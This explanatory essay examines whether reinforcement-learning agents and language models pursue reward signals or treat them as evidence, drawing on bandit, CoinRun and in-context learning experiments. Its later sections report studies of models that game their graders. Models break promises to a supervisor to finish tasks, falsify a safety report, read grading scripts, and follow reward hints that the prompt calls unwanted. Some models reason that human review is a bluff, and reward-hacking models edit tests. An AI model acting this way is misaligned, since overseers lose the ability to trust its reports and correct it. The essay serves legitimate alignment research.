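Sasnauskas and colleagues' main test used bandits with five levers and 500 pulls. Each lever had an average payoff between 0 and 1, plus noise on every pull. An attacker falsified 40% of the readings by adding a fixed offset to each lever's display, positive for some levers and negative for others, and was penalized if the offsets were too large overall. They used RL to train the attackers to reduce the agent's real payoff. They also trained a second version of the transformer, AT-DPT, at the same time as a population of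 attackers. AT-DPT received the false readings, but the oracle still gave it the lever with the highest real average payoff.

The table shows regret in real payoff, so lower is better. Pulling levers at random would give a regret of about 167. The robust version of UCB discards the most extreme readings for each lever before averaging.

| Method | Accurate readings | Random fixed offsets | Attacker trained against this method |
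|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Ordinary DPT lost about five times as much under attack as it did with accurate reward readings. This again shows that the agent depends on the reward input, but it doesn't help decide between the accounts. AT-DPT lost less than half as much as DPT under attack, but played slightly worse than DPT when the readings were accurate.

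To see how such a defence can work, suppose one lever has a true average reward of 0.8, and the attacker subtracts 1.5 from 40% of its readings. Another lever has a true average of 0.4, and the attacker adds 1.5 to 40% of its readings. The average readings are then 0.2 and 1.0, so a method that compares averages picks the worse lever. But the first lever's readings fall into two groups, a larger one around 0.8 and a smaller one around −0.7, and no lever in training has an average reward below 0. An agent that has learned how attackers behave can treat the larger group as the true one. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly suggest that AT-DPT uses knowledge of which tasks are likely and corrects its beliefs for the corruption.

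AT-DPT is the first agent in these experiments whose behaviour counts against pursuit. Under the attacks aimed at AT-DPT, Thompson sampling had a regret of 106.3, so the readings must often have favoured worse levers. An agent that maximised its readings would have chosen those levers, and so would one that repeated whatever showed a high number. AT-DPT mostly didn't choose them. Its behaviour fits an evidence agent that allows for false readings. It also fits a more elaborate stored rule, since a network could learn the right response to each pattern of readings without estimating any payoffs.

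The robustness was also fairly specific to the kind of attack. Against random offsets, AT-DPT did no better than DPT. Sasnauskas and colleagues then trained attackers to adjust to the agent's past choices, which raised the regret of an AT-DPT trained only on fixed attacks to 88.1. A version trained against these adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but its average regret when the displayed rewards were accurate was 21.3. The agents seem to have learned how particular kinds of attacker falsify the displayed rewards, rather than how to tell displayed rewards from actual payoffs in general.

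The same training worked much better in a bandit where two hidden numbers determine the payoffs of all ten levers. Attacks raised DPT's regret from 3.35 to 71.42, whereas AT-DPT's regret was 3.89 without attacks and 2.49 with them. Because the levers' payoffs are linked, an agent can use the rewards it observes from some levers to detect false rewards from others.

The method also worked in a 5 × 5 dark room with two goals, worth 1 and 2 per step. The attacker could raise or lower an observed reward by 1, enough to make the lesser goal look like the better one. Under attack, DPT's average total reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5, while AT-DPT's fell only from 267.4 to 242.2. AT-DPT gave up more reward for its robustness here, collecting 13% less than DPT when there was no attack.

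These results depended on an oracle that knew the real payoffs. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the oracle's answers in the bandit with the second-best lever, AT-DPT's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The experiments show that a network can learn to discount false rewards if its training signal doesn't depend on the rewards it observes. Neither transformer learned by maximising reward, so the experiments don't show what an RL-squared agent would do.

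### Rewards that exist but don't always show

A reading can also be absent. Monitored MDPs, in which a separate process decides whether the agent sees its reward, cover this case. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) defines them as follows. At each step the environment generates a reward r. A monitor, which has a state and actions of its own, turns it into what the agent observes:

r̂ ~ M(r, s_M, a_M)

where s_M is the monitor's state and a_M is the agent's action towards the monitor. The result r̂ may be a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning that the reward is unobservable. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) puts it formally, the monitor has a single state and action, gives no reward of its own and always shows r̂ = r.

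A blank display on the first pull of the 0.9/0.1 bandit leaves the agent's belief at 0.5, whereas a zero would change it. This holds only if blanks are equally likely whatever the payoff. If the display failed only when the arm paid a coin, a blank would prove that the arm had paid.

*Beyond Optimism* gives the example of a button that makes rewards visible. Pushing the button is a poor action, but the agent can't learn the best policy without pushing it. In an older framework, active RL, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* treats active RL as too simple for settings where the reward's visibility depends on a process with its own dynamics.

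*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* describes an earlier method that learns a table of estimated rewards from the visible ones and uses the estimates to update its values. This lets the agent learn about actions whose reward it can't currently see. The agent doesn't pursue the readings themselves, but only because its designers built it to treat them as evidence about the payoff. It needs to have seen the reward of every action in every state at least once, and the task is unsolvable if rewards are never visible.

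An RL-squared agent would have to learn from outer training that the display and the payoff are separate. Suppose the display of the 0.9/0.1 bandit stays blank until the agent spends one pull pressing a button. With n pulls, never pressing the button earns 0.5n coins on average. Pressing it first earns nothing on that pull, an average of 0.5 on the next and at least 0.82 on each later pull. With three pulls, pressing earns 1.32 coins on average and not pressing earns 1.5. With four, pressing earns 2.14 and not pressing earns 2. An evidence agent therefore presses the button only if it has at least four pulls. A pursuit agent presses it with as few as two, because a blank display adds nothing to its total reading.

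The difference is clearer if keeping the display on costs the agent 0.1 coins per pull. An evidence agent switches the display off for the last pull, because no later choice can use the reading. A pursuit agent still pays, because it can't collect a reading with the display off.

If outer training scored the agent by its coins minus any fees, it would reinforce the evidence agent's choices in both cases. Monitored tasks are therefore better for training pursuit out of an agent than for detecting it in one whose display has always been accurate. Such an agent has never encountered a blank, a button or a fee, so if it pressed the button too early or paid for the last reading, it might only be following a habit that worked well elsewhere.

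## How do agents that never observe reward differ?

Most RL agents never observe their reward, but they may still observe a lot about how well they are doing. An agent that sees it has reached a coin, or that a test has passed, can learn much the same thing as it would from observing a reward.

### Four points of comparison

The table compares two agents that both have a memory and fixed weights.

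| | Reward among the inputs | No reward input |
|---|---|---|
| What can change its behaviour | Rewards and all other observations | Other observations only |
| What happens when the payoff rule changes | It can adapt, if training gave it a use for reward | It carries on as before, unless another observation reveals the change |
| What a goal can refer to | Things in the environment, or the reward reading itself | Things in the environment, or reward as the agent knows it from another source |
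| What can stand in for reward | It needs no stand-in | A visible score, a reached object, test results |

Without the reward input, a bandit agent performs at chance, but other tasks can provide other information about what to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. With its weights fixed and without observing any reward, Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", so it had learned a slightly wrong goal from the examples.

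The possible stand-ins for reward respond differently when the reward rule changes. A score counter on the screen follows the new rule if the same program computes the score and the reward. A coin looks the same whether or not it still gives reward. Test results are in between, since they change when someone edits the tests but not when the programmer's wishes change.

The third row of the table is the least obvious. In a slide presentation on value and reward, de Font Reaulx points out that an agent in a standard MDP both learns from reward and aims for it. The slides describe an alternative in which a hidden parameter determines what is valuable, and rewards are observations of that parameter. Other observations can then also change what the agent wants. For example, a person who wants a donut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they have received no reward.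 An agent with no reward input could also have this kind of goal if it has other evidence about the hidden parameter.

### CoinRun

The best-known example of an agent that kept pursuing the same target when the reward moved comes from CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives a fixed reward, the only one in the game, and ends the level.

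Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

It still often picked up the coin, because the coin was in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that moved right, jumping or ducking at random, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

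An agent that runs to the end could be heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that estimates the expected return, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, and the agent's behaviour followed the cruder one, which was to move right.

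### What a reward input could have corrected

The CoinRun agent observed a single frame of pixels at each step, but not its reward. It had no memory, because its network had no recurrent layer and received no earlier frames.

Adding the last reward to those inputs would have made no difference. Every reward before the coin is 0, and the coin ends the level, so the added input would be 0 every time the network chose an action. A weight on an input that is always 0 has no effect on the agent's choices and gets a gradient of 0, so training would leave it at its random starting value. The input would still be 0 at test time, when the coin is moved.

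Memory alone would not have helped much either. An agent that remembers reaching the end of a level and notices that the level is still going has evidence that its usual target no longer gives reward. But in training, levels never continued after the agent reached the end, so the agent would have had no reason to learn what to do next.

The reward input becomes useful if the payoff rule varies between trials. Suppose that a trial consists of five levels, each with a coin in the middle and a flag at the end. In half of the trials the coin gives a reward, in the other half the flag does, and touching either one ends the level. This is a two-lever bandit in which each pull takes a whole level. An agent with a memory and a reward input can guess on the first level and be right on the other four, which gives an average of 4.5 rewards. Without the reward input, the average is 2.5. (If only the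 rewarded object ended the level, the agent wouldn't need the reward input, because the end of the level would carry the same information.)

A simpler remedy for the original problem was to vary the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues also found that more variation fixed the problem. The network in these experiments still doesn't observe reward, but the training reward now distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, so the weight updates favour a policy that goes for the coin. Varied training gives the agent a better fixed target, whereas a reward input lets it find out which of several targets currently applies.

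*CoinRun* reports a different remedy, an agent called ACE that continued to learn in the changed levels without reward information. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. This shows that an agent can correct its target without observing reward in the new situation, although ACE did so through continued learning rather than in-context adaptation with fixed weights.

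Observing reward would be more informative in another game from Langosco and colleagues. The agent collects keys to open chests and receives a reward for each chest it opens. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test time, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless. An agent that observed its reward could have noticed that it was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys. But this was equally true in every training level, so training would have done little to teach it to use the information.

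The same agent was occasionally distracted by the inventory in the corner of the screen, which shows the keys it has already collected, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. It probably mistook the icons for keys it could still collect, because they look alike, but this shows that an agent without a reward input can also end up chasing a display.

### An agent that observed reward and ignored it

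Shah and colleagues describe an agent that went wrong even though it could see its reward, so the failure in CoinRun doesn't show that agents go wrong only because they can't see theirs.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that learned by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. It received a positive reward for a correct sphere and a negative reward for an incorrect one, and it observed its past reward. Some training episodes included an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had left.

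Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept collecting negative rewards. It did far worse than a random policy, although its inputs showed that it was making mistakes.

The expert bot probably had the same effect as the lamp in the earlier bandit, which was so reliable that the agent learned to respond only weakly to reward. The agent may well have learned to use reward in episodes without an expert, but it had never encountered a partner whose advice conflicted with its rewards. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones.

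### Reinforcement without pursuit

In the CoinRun experiment, an agent trained on reward learned to pursue something else. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that deep RL probably won't produce reward optimisers by default. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward.

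Turner's main example is a robot that someone trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened only its computations about rubbish.

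Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, so it doesn't particularly favour agents that want reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness, but people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

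He also argues that an agent with other goals would have a reason to avoid the button. A robot that cares about tidying up can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. This argument applies only to agents that can predict their own training, which the CoinRun agent and a bandit network can't do.

Turner accepts that agents could pursue reward. If an agent already chooses an action because it expects a reward, and the reward arrives, training strengthens that way of choosing. He thinks capable agents will probably develop some weaker interest in reward after they have developed other goals. The scope of his essay's argument is disputed. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments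 that would settle the matter. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods.

### When reward is also an input

Policy gradient methods of this kind trained the original RL-squared agents, so the argument applies to outer training. But Turner's examples concern agents that don't receive reward as an input, and one of his replies works less well for agents that do.

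Turner asks why an agent early in training would think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it". He says an agent that puts rubbish away in a blue room might equally well think "if putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall, do it". Neither thought seems likely to arise, so training has no such thought to strengthen.

Unlike the blue wall, reward in RL-squared is already among the network's inputs, so the network doesn't have to learn that it exists. Reward also changes with the agent's success, whereas the wall is blue whatever the agent does. Outer training on varied bandits therefore strengthens computations about reward that Turner's rubbish robot lacked.

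However, an agent can use past reward to choose actions without pursuing reward, and when the readings are accurate, an evidence agent or a rule agent earns as much as a pursuit agent. So Turner's argument still holds against the claim that pursuit is automatic, but it no longer supports the stronger view that the network has nothing from which to build a goal about reward.

Turner also considers an agent trained on many kinds of task, such as mazes and sonnets. Meta-RL similarly trains on many tasks by design. Each task strengthens its own skills only in its own setting, but all of the tasks could strengthen a computation about reward. Turner adds that training favours the rewarded activities themselves just as much, so pursuit of reward becomes more plausible but is still not the expected result.

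Developers now often take a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and train it further by RL. Turner wrote that this earlier training changes the computations that RL starts from, in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

### Beliefs about the grader

A language model can learn what reward is by reading about it. It can also learn that a grader scores its answers, and form beliefs about which answers that grader scores highly, without receiving any numerical reward as an input. The lack of a reward input therefore does not prevent the model from having a goal that refers to reward, which is the main complication in comparing it with agents that observe reward.

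Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far such beliefs guide behaviour. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they change the belief and see whether the behaviour follows:

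1. They write a description of a fictional world in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. Another language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. These describe what each party prefers, but never show a model acting on it.
3. They finetune one copy of the model on these documents, which means continuing its training on them. They finetune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
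4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the style in question.

For a style f, the result is

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership opposes it) − R(leadership wants f, grader opposes it)

where R is the share of answers that use f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The two parties have to disagree because, in early experiments, models often inferred that everyone shared the same preference when the documents described only one party's. In that case, a model that writes code in the grader's favourite style may just be trying to please its users.

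Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, they replaced coding style with honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but to get permission for the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. It can then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

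| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model loyal to OpenAI's leadership would show the opposite pattern, with more broken promises in the right-hand column. The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. A second test, in which the model can falsify a safety report, showed a similar contrast.

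The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the finetuning, so the 87% rate doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Most of the change came from the other condition, in which the belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%.

The results on coding style cover four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as RL continued, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was strong on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

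Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, or get a high score by cheating. Both had learned to edit the tests meant to check their code. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the training had apparently taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than that one way of cheating.

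In terms of the coin machine, these models have learned that the display doesn't match the coins, and they follow the display. A fixed habit can't easily explain this, because there was nothing useful to learn about single or double quotation marks before the documents gave them a meaning. The model must at least have a general tendency to do what it thinks the grader wants. This is better evidence of something like pursuit than any RL-squared experiment has produced, even though it concerns a belief about a grader instead of a stream of observed rewards.

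It is not evidence that the models value reward for its own sake. A model might try to please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, and the method can't distinguish the two motives. Højmark and colleagues treat both as reward-seeking.

### How far the finetuning can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues draw conclusions about the original model from measurements of a finetuned copy, assuming that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They acknowledge that they did not broadly compare the two models on unrelated prompts, which might have revealed other changes.

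Finetuning appears to have had at least two side effects. Some finetuned models produced garbled text, and the researchers discarded those answers. In the honesty test, both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises to well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, regardless of what the grader rewarded. Comparing the two copies removes a side effect only if it is equally strong in both.

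The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but it also means the method can favour the grader in a model trained to please someone else.

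Such a general bias would not explain why the gap grew during the o3 run, because the researchers used the same documents at every checkpoint. Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, or their longer reasoning might have given them more chance to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found none that accounted for the results. Still, the trend comes from a single RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and models often failed to recall the documents in more complex settings.

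### A reward hint in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post about checkpoints from the same kind of o3 training, describes a more direct test. Højmark and colleagues use a similar task. A user asks for an odd or an even number, but metadata in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards the opposite. The model can follow either the request or the hint.

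This resembles the comparison agent in Hubinger's side-channel proposal that sees the next rewards in advance. The model only has to decide whether the reward matters more than the request.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, and more often than the released version of o3, which had also gone through safety training. It sometimes did so even when the prompt explained that this would be misaligned and unwanted. It even followed a hint written in an obscure programming language, which it decoded using only its own reasoning.

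The post renames the reward field to address the objection that such a conspicuous hint practically invites the model to use it. The model also exploited the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", and did so increasingly over training, but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". It was therefore responding to the hint's meaning and not just its presence.

Readers disagreed about the model's goal. A common view was that it only seeks reward within the current episode, which would make it less worrying than a model with long-term plans. In the comments, one person involved in the work replied that "we can't tell what it is". The model's reasoning was long and convoluted, included guesses about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and could support almost any interpretation.

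Another commenter argued that a model hiding a long-term goal would avoid such an obvious hack, because it would reveal the model's misalignment and invite retraining. The reply was that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the hack was intended. When the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. It might also correctly judge that such a minor offence wouldn't lead to serious retraining.

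The reply seems stronger here, because an open hack is evidence against a hidden goal only if the model expects a penalty for being caught, and training for capabilities alone had given it little reason to expect one. The simplest explanation may still be that the model's goal is reward in the episode, but this experiment can't confirm it.

### Did these models observe their scores?

It is unclear whether the o3 checkpoints belong among agents that never observe reward. Højmark and colleagues describe the o3 run and their own method without stating whether the models received numerical scores in their context during RL. If the models did not receive scores, their responses to the grader must come from what they had read, the weight updates, and other clues in their tasks.

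Højmark and colleagues note that programming tasks often make it clear what the grader checks, such as whether certain tests pass. Some o3 checkpoints frequently searched for the grading script and read it. A model that can run the tests while it works also receives something close to an observed reward, since it can try a solution, see the result and try again without any change to its weights.

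A grading script shows the model the payoff rule before it acts, like the hint in the toy environment. A test result shows the outcome of something the model has already tried, like the observed reward in RL-squared. Training with either one could teach a model to care about its grader, but only the test result would train it to adapt to feedback within an episode.

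## What do language models do when scores appear in their context?

A language model can observe its reward without a special input. Someone scores the model's answer and adds the answer and score to the text the model reads before its next attempt. Its later answers can then depend on all of its earlier scores, even though its weights stay fixed. The context acts as an RL-squared agent's memory, each attempt is an episode, and the series of attempts on one task is a trial.

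Unlike an RL-squared agent, an ordinary language model has had no outer training on such trials. Its weights come from predicting text and from later training with other aims. Some researchers only prompt a model with its past scores, while others train it across several attempts, as in meta-RL. The table compares an RL-squared agent with one system of each kind.

| | RL-squared | Prompted model (Song and colleagues) | Trained model (LaMer) |
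|---|---|---|---|
| What carries over between attempts | Memory state | Past answers and their scores | Past moves and the model's written reflections |
| How it learns the result | A number | A number with the label "Reward" | A sentence stating that the attempt failed |
| What the weights were trained for | Total reward over the trial | Predicting text, then general-purpose training | Discounted reward over up to three attempts |

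### Why a model might raise its score

Suppose someone shows a model ten of its own essays with their marks, and its eleventh essay gets a higher mark. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Compliance:** the prompt asked for a higher mark, and the model did as it was asked.
- **Imitation:** the model learned from text in which people revise their work after receiving marks, and it continues the record as such texts usually continue.
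- **Pursuit:** the model chooses whatever it expects to raise the mark, whether or not anyone asked for this.

Showing that the model uses the marks doesn't rule out imitation. Algorithm Distillation, for example, responds to observed rewards because it imitates a learner that did so. The explanations make different predictions when the prompt changes:

| Change to the prompt | Compliance | Imitation | Pursuit |
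|---|---|---|---|
| No request to raise the score | No special effort to raise it | Whatever similar texts would contain | Still tries to raise it |
| A request for a lower score | Lowers it | Probably lowers it | Still tries to raise it |
| A warning that the score is wrong and the user wants the original task done | Does the task | Whatever similar texts would contain | Still follows the score |

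A language model can read such a warning, which a bandit network can't.

Changing what a model reads in training is another way to test for imitation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have studied whether training a model on documents about a language model behaviour makes it more likely to show that behaviour, with reward hacking as the test case. If so, a model's response to scores would depend partly on what it has read about how models respond to them.

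### Early tests

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on bandit problems, with a description of the problem and the full history of pulls and rewards in the prompt. The models did not explore reliably without substantial help, according to a later summary in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

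Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, used text classification instead. The model guesses a label for each text, and its only feedback is whether the guess earned a reward. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, a Llama model prompted with its past guesses and their rewards ended at 1.8% accuracy, no better than at the start. Two versions that kept only the rewarded guesses reached 17.8% and 45.4%. The best version, which also chose at random which of those guesses to include in the prompt, reached 58.4%, compared with an upper bound of 78.0%.

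If the context contains only rewarded guesses, the reward is the same every time and no longer distinguishes one guess from another. The model can treat the record as a list of correct examples and copy the pattern, which language models already do well. The failure with the full record suggests that this model could not use the reward to separate its good guesses from its bad ones. (*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly describes bandit tests as showing when prompting is enough and when a model needs explicit help from a bandit method.)

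### Prompting with numerical rewards

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, report much better results with newer models and a very simple procedure:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. A scorer gives the attempt one or more numbers.
3. The attempt and its numbers, each with the label "Reward", go into the context.
4. The prompt repeats the task and adds an instruction. It asks either for an answer unlike all the previous ones or for one that "can achieve higher rewards".

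In the "preset" version, the two instructions alternate. In the "autonomous" version, the model chooses between them at each attempt.

One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. With a different prompt, GPT-4.1 also scored the attempts by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24. In ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, GPT-4.1 mini carried out science experiments and received rewards from the environment for completing parts of a task.

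Song and colleagues compared their method with three others. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own work in words, and in Reflexion it writes a reflection based on the reward. The table shows the best result each method had reached by its last attempt, averaged over the problems.

| Method | Game of 24, success rate | ScienceWorld, return out of 100 |
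|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Numerical rewards, preset | 90% | 88 |
| Numerical rewards, autonomous | 84% | 87 |

The method also did well in creative writing, where the model had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, ending each paragraph with a given sentence. An automatic judge chose its passages over Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and over Best-of-N's in 94%.

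Results on competition mathematics were less one-sided. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the method raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B from 22.5% to 46.7%. Self-Refine reached 43.3%, and the 3.3-point gap is equivalent to one question in a set of 30. With the model's longer reasoning mode switched on, Self-Refine did slightly better, at 83.3% against the method's 80.0%.

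### Does the model use the number?

The success rate for the Game of 24 counts a problem as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, so a model could do well just by trying many different answers. Half of the preset instructions call for this. Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards matter by changing the procedure in several ways and plotting the results for comparison.

The model did significantly worse when it was asked only for different answers and saw no rewards, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains. It also did worse when every reward was 0, and when the context held only the last three attempts. Always asking for higher rewards worked about as well as the full method.

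These controls make it likely that the rewards help, but each control changed something besides the information in the rewards. The control without rewards also removed the request to raise them. The control that set every reward to 0 kept the request but wrongly marked every attempt as a failure, which might lead the model to abandon a good approach.

A cleaner control would shuffle the rewards among the attempts. For example, if three attempts earned 0, 3 and 6, the prompt might list their rewards as 6, 0 and 3. Only the pairing of answers and rewards would change, so any drop in performance would show that the model relies on the correct pairing. Demircan and colleagues ran a similar test with random rewards, but their model was predicting another agent's moves rather than trying to improve its own.

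To test how rewards affect the network's internal activity, Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B sets of five past passages, each randomly assigned a reward of 1 or 10. They measured how strongly each attention head, a component that determines which earlier words influence the next one, attended to each passage. Attention differed significantly with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597 heads, 249 attended more to high-reward passages and 348 to low-reward ones.

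Since the rewards were random, the quality of the passages can't explain this result. These heads respond to the number, but the test doesn't show that they influence the network's output. Some of them might respond to any change from 1 to 10, even if the label were "Page" instead of "Reward".

In the most informative test, GPT-4.1 mini had to reproduce the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended, starting with only their titles. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46, while the model with numerical rewards in its context reached 0.59 over 200 attempts. Because it couldn't have memorised these abstracts, the rewards were its only source of information about their wording beyond the titles.

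However, recall doesn't penalise extra words, so writing a longer abstract can also raise the score. A model that discovered this would be using its rewards, but its highest-scoring abstract might not accurately reflect the paper's content.

Song and colleagues describe their results as reinforcement learning that happens while the model is running. That fairly describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why the model tries to raise its rewards. The simplest explanation is that the model is following its instruction, which is explicitly to get higher rewards. They also ran a version without any instruction, which is the right kind of test. But even if the model still improved, imitation could explain it, because the word "Reward" next to a number already suggests that higher is better.

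### Training across several attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained a language model in nearly the same way that RL-squared agents are trained. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task from the same starting position, stopping once one succeeds. After a failure, the model receives a record of its moves and the sentence "The task is NOT successfully completed." It then writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.

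A successful attempt earns a training reward of 10 and a failed one earns 0. For an action at step t of attempt n, the return that training uses is

G = g + Σ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g(m), for every later attempt m

where g is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the current attempt, g(m) is the reward of a later attempt, and γ is a separate discount factor between attempts. At its usual value of 0.6, a success on the next attempt counts for 6 and one on the attempt after that for 3.6.

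The discount factor γ determines how much immediate reward the model should give up to explore. Suppose success earns a reward of 10, and the model gets a second attempt only if the first fails. A familiar plan succeeds half the time on either attempt, so it is worth 5 + γ × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.5 at γ = 0.6. An exploratory plan succeeds only 40% of the time at first, but what the model learns raises that to 80% on the second attempt. The exploratory plan is worth 4 + γ × 10 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 6.88, so training favours exploring. At γ = 0.3, the familiar plan is worth 5.75 and the exploratory plan 5.44, so training favours the familiar plan. Ordinary RL corresponds to γ = 0.

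The policy also produces the reflection, so training reinforces the kinds of reflection that come before a successful attempt. The model thus learns to write useful notes to itself.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared LaMer with several ordinary RL methods. The strongest of these was GiGPO, which LaMer also uses as its outer algorithm. Both methods used the same number of attempts per weight update. The tasks were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Minesweeper, and a simulated online shop in which the model must buy a specified product.

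| Success rate | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, one attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| LaMer, one attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| GiGPO, up to three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| LaMer, up to three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and shopping, LaMer does worse at first and much better by the third attempt, as one would expect from a model that has learned to explore. LaMer also did best on Minesweeper with a higher discount factor, 0.9. Exploration is especially useful in Minesweeper because what a player learns by opening squares still holds when the same board restarts.

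LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on kinds of household tasks it had not been trained on. It succeeded 81.0% of the time on tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and 50.2% of the time on tasks that involve moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Jiang and colleagues did not train on a much wider range of tasks, so the results support adaptation to related tasks but not to completely new ones. Training took about twice as long as ordinary RL because a model can't begin its second attempt until the first has ended.

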